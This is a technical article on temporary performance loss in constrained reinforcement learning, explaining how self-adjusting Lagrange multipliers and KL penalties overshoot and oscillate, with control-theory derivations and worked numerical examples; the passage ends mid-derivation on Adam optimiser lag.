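# Temporary capability loss when constraint pressure changes during training

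## Constrained training and what counts as a temporary collapse

Transient capability collapse is a temporary loss of task performance while a machine-learning model is being trained and the pressure on it to respect a constraint is changing. It arises in reinforcement learning, where a model improves by trial and error against a numerical reward. For example, a robot training to cross a room without touching anything fragile might first learn to cross fast, then almost stop moving as the penalty for contact increases, and later cross again, carefully. The name is only descriptive, and researchers who study these dynamics mostly use the terms "overshoot" and "oscillation". They have paid more attention to constraint violations than to the loss of performance.

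### Return, cost and limit

A policy is the model under training, viewed as a rule that assigns a probability to each action in each situation. The policy's return, $J(\pi)$, is the total reward its actions earn on average, usually with later rewards discounted slightly. Ordinary reinforcement learning searches for the policy with the highest return, with no other requirements.

A constraint adds a second stream of numbers, the cost. Stooke, Achiam and Abbeel (2020), in *Responsive Safety in Reinforcement Learning by PID Lagrangian Methods*, trained simulated robots in Safety Gym, a set of test environments from OpenAI. The robots range from a simple point to a four-legged machine with twelve joints, and they earn reward by reaching goals on an open floor. Hazards often lie on the way. Touching one adds to the cost without necessarily slowing the robot down, so the fastest route and the cleanest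 route differ. Write $J_C(\pi)$ for the total cost a policy runs up on average and $d$ for the cost limit. The problem is then

$$\max_{\pi} J(\pi) \quad \text{subject to} \quad J_C(\pi) \le d .$$

This is a constrained Markov decision process, which adds costs and limits to the standard mathematical model of step-by-step decisions. The constrained optimum, $J^*$, is the highest return that any policy can achieve while keeping to the limit.

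The textbook *Reinforcement Learning* (Bista, 2026) gives the usual reason for not simply subtracting a penalty from the reward. If a collision subtracts 100 points, a policy may still collide whenever it expects to gain more than 100 elsewhere, or when the designer has misjudged the scale. Keeping cost separate from reward lets the designer set the limit in its own units, such as contacts per episode, while the training process determines how to weigh cost against reward. The limit applies to an average, though, so a policy can satisfy it and still have bad episodes.

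### The multiplier as a price

The common way to solve the constrained problem is to fold it into a single quantity, the Lagrangian:

$$L(\pi, \lambda) = J(\pi) - \lambda \,\bigl(J_C(\pi) - d\bigr), \qquad \lambda \ge 0 .$$

The first term is the return. The bracket measures the violation: it is positive when the policy overspends its cost budget and negative when it has room to spare. The multiplier $\lambda$ converts units of cost into units of reward. Training adjusts the policy to raise $L$, and it adjusts the multiplier by the rule

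$$\lambda \leftarrow \max\bigl(0,\; \lambda + \eta\,(J_C(\pi) - d)\bigr),$$

where $\eta$ is a step size. While the policy breaks the limit, $\lambda$ grows. Once the policy has room to spare, $\lambda$ shrinks, and it stops at zero. Updating the two together in this way is primal-dual training.

When $\lambda$ is fixed, the term $\lambda d$ is constant and does not affect which policy is best. The problem then becomes ordinary reinforcement learning on the adjusted reward $R - \lambda C$, as *Constrained Reinforcement Learning Using Successor Representations* (2026) describes. The method is popular largely because any standard reinforcement learning algorithm can run on this reward.

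Bista calls the multiplier "a learned price of constraint violation". The same book gives the example of a drone that provides network coverage and can fly to a crowded spot at high power, hover with a moderate share of bandwidth, or return to its charger. Each action has a reward advantage (how much more reward it brings than the policy's average behaviour in that situation) and a cost advantage (the same comparison for cost, which here is network delay). An action's score is its reward advantage minus $\lambda$ times its cost advantage. Bista works out the case $\lambda = 4$, and the other rows use the same formula.

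| $\lambda$ | Fly to the crowded spot | Hover | Go to the charger |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 5.2 | 2.8 | 0.7 |
| 1 | 3.8 | 2.6 | 1.2 |
| 2.5 | 1.7 | 2.3 | 1.95 |
| 4 | −0.4 | 2.0 | 2.7 |

When the penalty weight $\lambda$ is low, the drone serves the crowd and delays mount up. At a moderate weight, it hovers. At $\lambda = 4$, the best-scoring action is to sit on the charger, which causes no delay but serves hardly anyone. The difference in behavior between the second row and the last comes from the change in $\lambda$, not from a loss of skill.

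The multiplier has a correct value, usually written $\lambda^*$, at which the penalised problem and the constrained one have the same solution. Under suitable conditions, the two problems are guaranteed to have the same optimal value, a property called "zero duality gap". *Towards a Practical Understanding of Lagrangian Methods in Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Spoor, Serra-Gómez and colleagues, 2025) cites an earlier judgement that finding $\lambda^*$ "can be as hard as solving the RL problem itself". A multiplier below $\lambda^*$ tends to produce policies that break the limit, and one above it tends to produce overcautious policies with poor returns. This makes a multiplier that adjusts itself appealing, but such a multiplier spends much of a run away from $\lambda^*$. Stooke and colleagues note that even if it started at exactly $\lambda^*$, it would not stay there, because the policy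 is only partly optimised at each step.

### The KL penalty in language-model training

Language models meet a close relative of this penalty in reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). Lambert (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, describes three steps: train a language model that can follow requests, use human comparisons between responses to train a reward model that scores them, and then optimise the language model against those scores. Since the scores are imperfect, the last step usually carries a charge for moving away from a reference model, most often the model as it stood before this step. For a prompt $x$ and response $y$ the objective is

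$$\max_{\pi}\; \mathbb{E}\bigl[r(x,y)\bigr] - \beta\, D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\pi \,\|\, \pi_{\mathrm{ref}}), \qquad D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\pi \,\|\, \pi_{\mathrm{ref}}) = \mathbb{E}_{y \sim \pi}\!\left[\log \frac{\pi(y \mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y \mid x)}\right].$$

The KL divergence is zero when the two models give every response the same probability. It grows large when the trained model favours responses to which the reference model gives low probability. For example, a response that has gone from probability 0.005 to 0.5 contributes a log ratio of about 4.6 each time the trained model produces it. The KL coefficient $\beta$ plays the same role as $\lambda$, but there is no limit $d$, so any departure from the reference is penalised. In the basic version, $\beta$ is also a constant chosen by the designer, although some systems adjust it automatically.

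### Three tests for a transient collapse

Performance falls during training for many reasons, most of them unrelated to constraints. An episode counts as a transient capability collapse here if it meets three criteria.

- **Depth.** Return drops from a level the policy had already reached to one below the constrained optimum $J^*$.
- **Timing.** The drop coincides with a change in constraint pressure.
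- **Recovery.** The drop later reverses while the objective stays the same.

The depth test counts only the part of a fall in return that lies below $J^*$. Nearly every policy starts training below $J^*$, so a low score at the start is not a collapse. A policy that has been earning extra reward by ignoring the limit must lose some of it once the penalty takes effect, so a fall from above $J^*$ down to $J^*$ is the intended result of the constraint. Below $J^*$, the policy is losing return because it is more restrained than the limit requires. The timing test shows only that a collapse coincided with a change in pressure, not that the change caused it. An experiment that changed the pressure alone would be better evidence. For recovery, movements of $\lambda$ do not count as a change of objective, since the task and the limit stay the same.

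In Stooke and colleagues' experiments with the four-legged robot, cost and return both oscillated under the ordinary multiplier rule at four different cost limits. The multiplier oscillated too, a quarter of a cycle out of step with the cost. A modified multiplier rule damped the oscillations and kept returns good. The drops in return match a temporary collapse fairly well in timing and recovery, but their depth is harder to establish because a plot of returns does not show $J^*$. Spoor and colleagues knew of no earlier benchmark that compared self-adjusting multipliers with a measured optimum, so they built one. For each of eight tasks, they trained policies at 25 fixed values of $\lambda$, from 0.1 to 10, and traced the best return available at each level of cost. However, their main comparison averages over the last 5% of training, so it would not show a dip in the middle of a run.

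The usual vocabulary contributes to this gap. "Overshoot" in this literature generally means *cost* overshoot, where the policy exceeds the limit. Stooke and colleagues score a training run by summing its violations over all iterations, so an iteration with cost far below the limit adds nothing. The score therefore leaves out the overcautious half of the cycle, which appears only in the return curve. More recent work keeps this emphasis. *Enhance the Safety in Reinforcement Learning by ADRC Lagrangian Methods* (2026) presents its contribution as "reducing oscillation during training", and *Augmented Lagrangian Multiplier Network for State-wise Safety in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) calls the instability a broadly recognised challenge even with a single multiplier. In the sections that follow, "overshoot" covers both directions.

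### Neighbouring phenomena

A constraint can cause a lasting drop in return that is easily mistaken for a collapse. In one of Spoor and colleagues' tasks, a simple robot steers towards goals past hazards. With an ordinary self-adjusting multiplier, training ended with an average return of 22.8 under a cost limit of 25 (with average cost slightly over the limit) and 6.6 under a limit of 10. The best fixed multiplier for the lower limit did no better, at 5.8, so the tight limit itself lowers return in this task. In another task, return was about 42 under both limits. Low return under a constraint is therefore not evidence of collapse until one knows what return the constraint allows, which varies with the task and the limit.

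Reward over-optimisation also involves a decline, but the constraint pressure is too weak rather than too strong. The score from the reward model keeps climbing while the real quality of the responses peaks and then falls. Lambert describes an experiment that split a set of human preferences in half and trained a reward model on each half, one to train the language model and one to test it. At around 150,000 training samples, gains on the first stopped carrying over to the second. Verma (2026), in *What Broke & Why*, a practitioner's account of failed training runs, mentions a reward that rose for 1,302 steps while accuracy fell. The measured return does not drop in either case, and further training on the same reward does not fix the problem. According to Lambert, a stronger KL penalty reduces over-optimisation at a given distance from the reference model. The same change would bring on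 or deepen a transient collapse.

Entropy measures how widely a policy spreads its probability over different actions or responses. In language models that train on problems with checkable answers, it often falls to "a markedly low level", as *Revisiting Entropy in Reinforcement Learning for Large Reasoning Models* (2025) puts it. The training method in NVIDIA's *Scaling Up RL* (2025) learns by comparing several sampled answers to the same question, so learning stalls when the answers become too similar. Sampling more randomly only delayed the decline. This loss fails the recovery test when it is permanent. It may also fail the timing test, because the influences that *Revisiting Entropy* identifies are the clipping of updates, the reuse of older samples and the diversity of the training data, none of which is a constraint's weight. *Quantile Advantage Estimation* (2025) warns that remedies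 for entropy collapse can cause the opposite problem, "entropy explosion", where the policy becomes so random that noise overwhelms the learning signal. Such a swing falls within the scope of this report only if a change in constraint pressure triggered it.

*A Theory of Policy Optimization in Post-Training* (Huang, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) proves that a basic training method can cause "coverage collapse", in which the probability of the best response shrinks almost to zero, even if the model initially produced it at least one time in six. A KL penalty towards the starting model does not prevent this. Training then goes through a long plateau before progress picks up again. However, average reward rises throughout in the paper's construction, so there is no drop for the depth test to detect.

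### Two sources of changing pressure

Constraint pressure can change during a run even if no one adjusts the settings, because the multiplier follows its own update rule. This happens only when the limit binds. *Pareto-Dominant Clarification* (2026) trained a coding model under a budget for the average number of questions it could ask per episode. With budgets above one question, the multiplier stayed at zero throughout, so the constraint exerted no pressure. With budgets of 0.5 and 0.75, the multiplier rose early and then settled at a positive value, so a growing multiplier does not have to overshoot. When it does, the cause is the feedback between policy and multiplier, and the swing can repeat because that feedback continues.

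The other source is the designers, who change limits, penalties and reference models in the middle of training, often because a run has gone wrong. *Scaling Up RL* describes eight successive runs on one small language model. During these runs, the team added a penalty for responses that failed to end properly, doubled the permitted length, and several times replaced the reference model with a recent copy of the policy. Each replacement immediately brings the KL divergence to roughly zero without changing the policy.

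The method of changing the pressure matters as well as the size of the change. *Gradient Regularization Mitigates Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) compared these reference resets with a schedule that kept the original reference and divided $\beta$ by 2, then 3, and so on. In theory, both methods lead to the same best policy at every stage if each stage runs to completion. In practice, the schedule performed better than a constant $\beta$ but worse than the resets. The paper's explanation is that a fresh reference, unlike a fading penalty, keeps the policy near the good region found in the previous stage.

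When a designer loosens the limit, $J^*$ changes too, so a rise in return may show only that the new problem is easier. The sensible rule is that a designer's change can start an episode but cannot end one. After the change, return has to fall below the optimum of the *new* problem and then recover without further intervention. In NVIDIA's runs, scores on coding benchmarks dropped sharply in the middle of training and recovered after the team reset the reference model. This nearly qualifies as a temporary collapse, but the recovery needed the reset. The team had noticed that the KL term can come to dominate the objective as training goes on, which is consistent with excessive pressure. But the reset also cleared the optimiser's internal state, so the KL penalty is only one of two possible causes.

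## Why the policy and the multiplier oscillate

A self-adjusting multiplier $\lambda$ overshoots because it follows the running total of past violations, while the policy takes time to respond to changes in $\lambda$. By the time the policy meets the limit, $\lambda$ is too large, and it falls only while the policy is more restrained than the limit requires.

### One cycle

Suppose the robot in the room of fragile objects has a limit of 25 contacts per episode and currently makes 75, and the step size $\eta$ is 0.01. Each update adds about 0.01 × 50 = 0.5 to $\lambda$. If the correct value $\lambda^*$ is 3, $\lambda$ reaches it in six or seven updates. But the policy changes only slightly with each update, so the robot may still make 65 contacts at that point, and $\lambda$ keeps rising. When contacts fall to 25, $\lambda$ may be 10.

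At that moment $\lambda$ stops growing, but the pressure on the policy is at its greatest. Training keeps pushing contacts below 25, and the robot loses more and more speed. $\lambda$ falls slowly because a robot cannot make fewer than zero contacts, which limits the drop to 0.01 × 25 = 0.25 per update. Getting from 10 back to 3 therefore takes at least 28 updates, even if the robot stands still. Once $\lambda$ drops below 3, reward dominates again, contacts climb past 25 and the next cycle begins.

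*On PI Controllers for Updating Lagrange Multipliers in Constrained Optimization* (Sohrabi, Ramirez et al., 2024) describes the same alternation. Training ignores the constraint if the multiplier rises too little, and enforces it beyond the prescribed level if the multiplier rises too far or falls too slowly. In the paper's experiments, over-enforcement occurred outside reinforcement learning, in an image classifier allowed to keep at most 30% of its weights active. Under the ordinary multiplier rule, the classifier quickly became much sparser than required, then regained some of its capacity as training continued.

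### Platt and Barr's equation

Platt and Barr (1988), in *Constrained Differential Optimization*, showed that such oscillations follow from the update rules themselves. Their problem is to minimise $f(x)$ subject to $g(x) = 0$, where $x$ is the list of a network's parameters. For a policy, $f$ is the negative of the return and $g$ is the violation $J_C - d$. A constraint of the form $g \le 0$ behaves in the same way as long as $\lambda$ stays above zero. In continuous time the two updates are

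$$\frac{dx}{dt} = -\nabla f - \lambda \nabla g, \qquad \frac{d\lambda}{dt} = K_I\, g ,$$

where $K_I$ is the speed of the multiplier, the counterpart of $\eta$.

To find out how $x$ moves, differentiate the first rule with respect to time. The gradients change as $x$ moves, at rates set by the matrices of second derivatives, $\nabla^2 f$ and $\nabla^2 g$:

$$\frac{d^2x}{dt^2} = -\nabla^2 f\,\frac{dx}{dt} - \lambda \nabla^2 g\,\frac{dx}{dt} - \frac{d\lambda}{dt}\,\nabla g .$$

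Then replace $d\lambda/dt$ with $K_I g$ and collect terms:

$$\frac{d^2x}{dt^2} + A\,\frac{dx}{dt} + K_I\, g\,\nabla g = 0, \qquad A = \nabla^2 f + \lambda \nabla^2 g .$$

The same equation describes a weight on a spring moving through a thick liquid. The first term is inertia and the second is drag, with $A$ as the damping matrix. The third is a spring force that pulls $x$ towards the surface where $g = 0$. Ordinary gradient descent has no inertia because its speed depends only on the slope at the current point. The multiplier adds inertia by carrying the effect of past violations forward.

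Platt and Barr complete the analogy with an energy, written here with $K_I$ included:

$$E = \tfrac12 \left\|\frac{dx}{dt}\right\|^2 + \tfrac12 K_I\, g^2, \qquad \frac{dE}{dt} = -\frac{dx}{dt}^{\!\top} A\, \frac{dx}{dt} .$$

When $x$ first reaches the limit, $g$ is zero, so any remaining energy is kinetic and carries $x$ past the limit. Drag then removes the energy over the following swings. The system settles on the constraint if $x$ stays bounded and $A$ is positive definite, meaning that drag opposes motion in every direction. Platt and Barr note that quadratic objectives with piecewise linear constraints always meet this damping condition.

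There is no such guarantee for neural networks, and it fails even in one of Platt and Barr's examples. The task was to recover a grid of zeros and ones, with exactly one 1 in each row and column, from a noisy signal. The objective was linear, so $\nabla^2 f$ was zero and any damping had to come from the constraints. The basic method oscillated without damping. Adding a penalty on the square of the violation damped the oscillation, and penalty strengths from 0.02 to 2.0 worked. If the constraints are also linear, $A$ is zero and the problem becomes the bilinear game that theorists use as a worst case.

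### Integral control and the quarter-cycle lag

Adding up the multiplier rule over time gives

$$\lambda(t) = \lambda(0) + K_I \int_0^t g(s)\, ds .$$

Control engineers call this integral control, in which the strength of the correction depends on the accumulated error. *SPPID* (Centorrino, Hoteit and colleagues, 2026) treats the parameters under training as the plant, meaning the thing to be controlled, the violation as the measured output, and the multiplier as the control input. A car's cruise control works the same way when it opens the throttle further for as long as the car is too slow.

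If a controller accumulates the error, and both the error and the control input settle at constant values, the error must be zero, because any other constant would keep the integral changing. Åström and Murray (2020) prove this in *Feedback Systems* without a model of the plant. In constrained training, it means that the multiplier can reach $\lambda^*$ without anyone computing it, provided the process settles. Designers therefore keep the integral even when they add terms that respond to the current violation or its trend.

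The disadvantage is that $\lambda$ lags the violation. It keeps rising until the violation ends, so it peaks when the policy starts to comply. In a steady oscillation with $g = \cos \omega t$, the multiplier varies as $(K_I/\omega)\sin \omega t$, which peaks a quarter of a cycle after $g$. The four-legged robot's curves show this shift, which Stooke and colleagues recognised as typical of a poorly tuned integral controller.

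### A worked example

Consider minimising $\tfrac12(x-3)^2$ subject to $x \le 1$. The variable $x$ could be a robot's speed, and the loss could be the return it forgoes. Without the limit, the best choice is $x = 3$, with a loss of 0. With the limit it is $x = 1$, with a loss of 2. The multiplier must then be 2 to balance the pull towards 3. The update rules are

$$\frac{dx}{dt} = -(x-3) - \lambda, \qquad \frac{d\lambda}{dt} = K_I (x-1),$$

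starting from $x = 3$ and $\lambda = 0$, like a policy that has finished training without a constraint and now has to meet one.

Both second derivatives are constant here ($\nabla^2 f = 1$ and $\nabla^2 g = 0$), so Platt and Barr's equation becomes

$$\frac{d^2x}{dt^2} + \frac{dx}{dt} + K_I(x-1) = 0 .$$

Trying solutions in which $x-1$ is proportional to $e^{st}$ gives $s^2 + s + K_I = 0$, and therefore $s = \tfrac12\bigl(-1 \pm \sqrt{1-4K_I}\bigr)$. The general one-variable formula of Sohrabi and colleagues gives the same roots. When $K_I$ exceeds 1/4, the number under the square root is negative and the solution oscillates:

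$$x(t) = 1 + 2e^{-t/2}\left(\cos \omega t + \frac{1}{2\omega}\sin \omega t\right), \qquad \omega = \sqrt{K_I - \tfrac14} .$$

Rearranging the first update rule gives the multiplier, $\lambda = 3 - x - dx/dt$. With $K_I = 4$, $\omega$ is about 1.94, and the run goes as follows.

| Time | $x$ | $\lambda$ | Loss | Stage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 3.00 | 0 | 0 | The constraint first applies |
| 0.26 | 2.76 | 2.00 | 0.03 | $\lambda$ reaches its correct value |
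| 0.94 | 1.00 | 4.50 | 2.00 | $x$ meets the limit and $\lambda$ peaks |
| 1.62 | 0.11 | 2.89 | 4.17 | Deepest overshoot |
| 1.88 | 0.22 | 2.00 | 3.86 | $\lambda$ is correct again |
| 2.56 | 1.00 | 0.89 | 2.00 | $x$ returns to the limit and $\lambda$ is at its lowest |
| 3.24 | 1.39 | 1.61 | 1.29 | Second peak of violation |
| 4.87 | 0.82 | 2.18 | 2.37 | Second, shallower overshoot |

The multiplier $\lambda$ passes its correct value at $t = 0.26$, when $x$ has barely moved. Over the next 0.68 units of time, it rises 2.5 above that value. The constraint itself accounts for the rise in loss from 0 to 2. The further rise to 4.17 and the recovery by $t = 2.56$ meet all three tests for a transient collapse. Each swing is about 44% as large as the one before and falls on the opposite side of the limit. Since $\lambda$ never falls below 0.89, the rule that stops it at zero never takes effect.

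With $K_I = 0.25$, the square root vanishes and the solution is $x(t) = 1 + (2+t)e^{-t/2}$. This is critical damping, the boundary between oscillating and not oscillating. $\lambda$ now climbs to 2 without passing it, and the loss never exceeds 2. But $x$ also stays above 1, and is still 1.81 at $t = 4$ and 1.08 at $t = 10$.

### Long violation or deep overshoot

Intermediate speeds fall between these two runs.

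| $K_I$ | Limit first met at | Peak $\lambda$ | Lowest $x$ | Highest loss | Net violation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | never | 2.00 (approached) | 1.00 (approached) | 2.00 (approached) | 8 |
| 0.5 | 4.71 | 2.13 | 0.91 | 2.18 | 4 |
| 1 | 2.42 | 2.60 | 0.67 | 2.71 | 2 |
| 2 | 1.46 | 3.36 | 0.39 | 3.41 | 1 |
| 4 | 0.94 | 4.50 | 0.11 | 4.17 | 0.5 |

The last column adds up $x - 1$ over the whole run, counting time under the limit as negative. The sum always equals $2/K_I$ because the multiplier has to climb from 0 to 2 and only violation can raise it. Åström and Murray derive the same inverse relation for controllers in general, and warn that too large an integral gain causes oscillation and possibly instability. Their rule of thumb for a plant like this one gives $K_I = 0.5$, which shortens the violation but allows an overshoot of about 4% of the initial gap.

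When $K_I$ is above 0.25, the oscillations decay by the same factor, $e^{-t/2}$, whatever its value, so raising it further only produces more and deeper swings in the same amount of time. With a very fast multiplier, the first swing would carry $x$ almost to −1, as far below the limit as it began above it, with a loss of nearly 8.

Only the fast multiplier overshoots, but it looks five times better than the slow one on a score that counts only violations, such as the one Stooke and colleagues use. The fast multiplier scores about 1.6 and the slow one about 8, where lower is better.

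Now suppose that training starts at exactly $\lambda = 2$, with $x$ still at 3. The multiplier ends where it began, so the net violation must be zero, and $x$ must spend time under the limit to cancel out the early violation. An integral rule must therefore overshoot when it starts with the right multiplier but the wrong policy. Even at $K_I = 0.25$, $x$ now dips to 0.73 and the loss rises to 2.58.

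The boundary at 0.25 also applies only to this example. In Sohrabi and colleagues' formula, the critical speed is proportional to the square of the objective's curvature, so with half the curvature, the multiplier has to be four times slower to avoid oscillation. Designers usually don't know the curvature for a neural network, so they can't tell in advance which speed is safe. Stooke and colleagues note that proofs of convergence have relied on a multiplier that moves more slowly than the policy, and that this slowness allows many violating policies before the penalty takes full effect.

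### Windup

In the first second of the $K_I = 4$ run, $\lambda$ accumulated more than twice what was needed because $x$ was slow to respond. Researchers sometimes call any such surplus windup. Control engineers use the word more narrowly, for an integral that keeps growing after the control input has reached a physical limit. Åström and Murray illustrate this with a car on cruise control that meets a 6° slope at $t = 5$ seconds. The throttle opens fully, but the car is still too slow, so the integral keeps growing. At 25 seconds the car is back at its target speed, but the controller's output still exceeds full throttle. The car speeds well past the target and settles at about 40 seconds. *Anti-Windup in PID Control* (Caparroz, Soltesz and colleagues, 2026) also lists overshoot and slow recovery among the effects of windup.

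A multiplier has no physical limit, but designers often give it an upper bound. One reason goes back to Platt and Barr, who suggest capping multipliers because they grow forever when constraints contradict each other. The same happens with a single limit that no policy can meet. Hou, Chen and Rui (2026), in *BCPPO*, keep $\lambda$ between 0 and 50. They describe windup as the integral behind $\lambda$ continuing to accumulate while $\lambda$ is at its bound. They fix this by freezing the stored integral whenever $\lambda$ is at a bound and the current error would push $\lambda$ beyond it.

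The lower bound can cause the same trouble. If a policy stays under its limit, the correct multiplier is zero, but a pure integral would keep falling, as Centorrino and colleagues point out. If the controller stored that raw total while a policy ran 10 units under its limit for 1,000 updates, the policy could then exceed the limit by 10 units for another 1,000 updates before any penalty appeared. The ordinary rule avoids this by storing zero whenever $\lambda$ would go negative, so the next violation raises the penalty at once.

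Rescaling the objective causes a milder form of saturation. Stooke and colleagues divide the whole objective by $1 + \lambda$ to keep large multipliers from causing huge parameter changes. The cost then has a weight of $\lambda/(1+\lambda)$, which cannot exceed 1. As $\lambda$ rises from 9 to 99, this weight rises only from 0.90 to 0.99, but the multiplier then has to fall eleven times as far to return to zero. The extra accumulation therefore adds little pressure but takes a long time to release.

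The surplus is largest when the initial policy is far from satisfying the constraint. *Conservative Distributional Reinforcement Learning with Safety Constraints* (2022) reports that the integral term usually grows rapidly when the limit is tight and the initial policy is unsafe. The method therefore replaces the running sum with a weighted average that gives old violations less and less weight. Åström and Murray's proof of zero error doesn't cover this average, because it depends on a full sum.

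Sohrabi and colleagues' image classifier is fairly direct evidence that the stored total causes the damage. In one version, each constrained layer had its own 30% limit. Under the ordinary rule, the layers finished between 5 and 28 percentage points below it, and the network classified 84.1% of test images correctly. Resetting each multiplier to zero as soon as its layer met the limit almost eliminated the overshoot and raised accuracy to 85.3%. The starting design and the task were the same, so the gain came from discarding the accumulated penalty, although a small part may come from extra capacity, since the layers finished as much as 1.2 points over the limit. Resets depend on knowing exactly when the network has met the limit, which is difficult when measurements are noisy.

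### Noise and delay

A reinforcement learning system estimates the cost of its policy from a limited batch of episodes. *Enhance the Safety in Reinforcement Learning by ADRC Lagrangian Methods* lists random transitions, estimation error and abrupt policy changes as disturbances that the multiplier turns into further oscillation. In the worked example, adding random measurement error to $x - 1$ keeps $x$ fluctuating around 1 indefinitely, and the typical size of the fluctuations grows with the square root of $K_I$. The fluctuations are therefore four times as large with $K_I = 4$ as with $K_I = 0.25$.

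Averaging over more data reduces the noise but makes the measurement older. In an experiment on fairness constraints, Sohrabi and colleagues updated the multipliers once per pass through the training set to measure the constraints exactly. Stooke and colleagues update $\lambda$ once per batch of about 13,000 steps. Between updates, the policy changes while the penalty stays the same.

Delay does more harm than noise because it removes damping. Suppose that the multiplier in the example responds to the value of $x$ from a time $\tau$ earlier. With $K_I = 4$, a delay of 0.26, about a twelfth of a cycle, is enough to stop the oscillations from dying out, and any longer delay makes them grow. With $K_I = 0.25$, the multiplier changes more slowly, and the delay must reach about 5.5 to have the same effect. *Augmented Lagrangian Multiplier Network for State-wise Safety in Reinforcement Learning*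 also attributes oscillation to the multiplier's delayed response, and it adds an immediate penalty on violations to compensate.

Momentum, a standard technique that carries part of each update into the next, can worsen the oscillation when designers apply it to the multiplier. Sohrabi and colleagues show that positive momentum can raise $\lambda$ faster than the ordinary rule while the violation is shrinking, and can even raise it after the policy has complied. They tested several common optimisers on a small classification problem with 70 constraints. None settled on the correct multipliers, but every method that did not diverge classified all the data correctly. An oscillating multiplier therefore does not prove that capability was lost, so capability has to be measured separately.

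### What the example leaves out

In the example, $x$ can fall any distance below its limit, and the further it overshoots, the faster $\lambda$ falls. In practice, the constrained quantity usually can't go below zero, so a tighter limit leaves less room beneath it and $\lambda$ falls more slowly. If the limit is zero, the ordinary rule can never lower $\lambda$. The example may therefore understate how long the overcautious phase lasts under a strict limit.

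Its damping is also constant. In a neural network, $A$ depends on $\lambda$ and changes as the parameters move. A larger multiplier increases damping in directions where the cost curves upward and reduces it where the cost curves downward, so damping in the downward-curving directions can be weakest when the pressure is highest. The target also moves. Stooke and colleagues start from randomly initialised policies, whose tendency to incur costs changes as they learn the task, so $\lambda$ has to change too.

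Measurements on simulated robots suggest that long violation is at least as common as deep overshoot. *Enhance the Safety* ran the ordinary multiplier with four learning algorithms on two tasks, pushing an object with a simulated car and steering a racing car to a goal. Average violation rates ranged from 55% to 81% of training. A steady, symmetrical oscillation around the limit would violate it about half the time, so these runs spent more time violating the limit than such an oscillation would.

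Stooke and colleagues' tests of different multiplier speeds contradict the example. A larger $K_I$ makes the first overshoot deeper in the example, but in their four-legged robot it made the cost oscillations smaller and eventually removed them. However, returns declined at high $K_I$. In one comparison, raising $K_I$ from 0.001 to 0.1 made the weight on cost swing between its extremes, and the researchers attribute the lower returns to this. Plausibly, the pressure reversed faster than the policy could follow, so cost stayed near its limit while the robot learned little about its task from many updates. Returns remained low in the long run, so they fail the recovery test for a transient collapse.

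The example oversimplifies recovery most. Its loss depends only on the current value of $x$, so returning to $x = 1$ restores performance exactly, however far $x$ has drifted. In actual training, a policy that has almost stopped moving has to recover using the experience it collects while hardly moving.

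## How a rising multiplier reduces capability

When $\lambda$ is above $\lambda^*$, a more restrained policy scores best, so the objective alone causes some loss of return. Further losses come from the way training updates the policy. A larger $\lambda$ changes the size and direction of each gradient step. It also makes the optimiser's and critic's running estimates out of date, because they were formed when $\lambda$ was lower. Researchers have measured several of these effects, though rarely while changing only the multiplier. The rest are inferences from the update rules.

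### The reward's share of the gradient

Stooke and colleagues divide the objective by $1+\lambda$, which gives the reward a weight of $1/(1+\lambda)$. In the worked example with $K_I = 4$, the correct multiplier is 2, at which the reward's weight is 33%. When the multiplier peaks at $\lambda = 4.5$, the weight is 18%.

This weight is the reward's true share only if the two gradients are equally long. If the cost gradient is ten times as long, the reward's share at $\lambda = 4.5$ is 1/46, or about 2%. Stooke and colleagues therefore propose multiplying the cost gradient by the ratio of the two lengths, so that reward and cost always have equal influence at $\lambda = 1$. With this correction, their simplest robot learned in nearly the same way whether they multiplied its rewards by 0.1, 1 or 10.

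A larger multiplier also adds noise to the update, which makes the reward's direction harder to detect. Suppose the estimates of the reward and cost gradients contain independent noise of equal variance. Adding $\lambda$ times the cost gradient then multiplies the variance of the noise by $1+\lambda^2$. At $\lambda = 4.5$, training needs about 21 times as much data to detect the reward's direction as clearly as at $\lambda = 0$. Rescaling the update doesn't help, because it shrinks the signal and the noise by the same factor.

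The closest measurement is the drop in the four-legged robot's returns under a fast multiplier. That comparison varied how fast the weight on cost changed and did not compare different constant weights, so the claim that a low share by itself caused the loss is an inference.

### Larger steps and sharper curvature

Without rescaling, the reward keeps its full weight and the weighted cost term is added to it. If the gradients of the two terms have equal length before weighting and point in the same direction, the combined gradient at $\lambda = 4.5$ is 5.5 times as long as the reward gradient alone. Stooke and colleagues rescale in all their experiments, including those with the ordinary multiplier, so they do not measure the damage that steps this large would do.

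A rising multiplier can also make a previously safe learning rate unsafe by increasing the curvature of the loss. On a loss with curvature $h$, gradient descent with learning rate $\alpha$ multiplies the distance from the minimum by $1-\alpha h$ at each step, so the distance shrinks only if $\alpha h$ is below 2. The penalised loss $f + \lambda g$ has curvature $f'' + \lambda g''$. For example, if $f'' = 1$, $g'' = 3$ and $\alpha = 0.2$, the distance shrinks only while $\lambda$ is below 3.

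| $\lambda$ | Curvature | Multiplier of the error per step | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 0.8 | Converges smoothly |
| 2 | 7 | −0.4 | Converges from alternating sides |
| 4.5 | 14.5 | −1.9 | Diverges |
| 4.5, rescaled | 2.6 | 0.47 | Converges smoothly |

In the third row, an error grows about 25-fold in five steps. In Platt and Barr's equation, the same curvature acts as useful drag because the equation describes continuous motion. With finite steps, too much drag makes the parameter overshoot the minimum and land further from it than it started.

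Rescaling prevents this because the curvature of the rescaled loss is a weighted average of $f''$ and $g''$, so it cannot exceed the larger of the two. But rescaling also makes the reward's steps 5.5 times smaller. In a neural network, the danger exists only in directions where the cost curves upward.

### Optimiser lag

When a larger $\lambda$ makes gradients grow, Adam, the most common optimiser for neural networks, takes steps that are too large until it adjusts. It keeps two running averages for each parameter, one of the gradient ($m$) and one of its square ($v$), and moves the parameter in proportion to $m/\sqrt{v}$, which scales the step to the recent size of the gradient. With the usual decay rates of 0.9 and 0.999, $m$ reflects roughly the last 10 updates and $v$ roughly the last 1,000, so $m$ adjusts to larger gradients long before $v$ does.

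Ellis, Jackson and colleagues (2024), in *Adam on Local Time*, derived the effect for a steady gradient that suddenly becomes $k$ times as large. At the $n$th update after the jump, the step relative to its normal size is

$$\frac{b_1^{\,n} + k\,(1-b_1^{\,n})}{\sqrt{b_2^{\,n} + k^2\,(1-b_2^{\,n})}},$$

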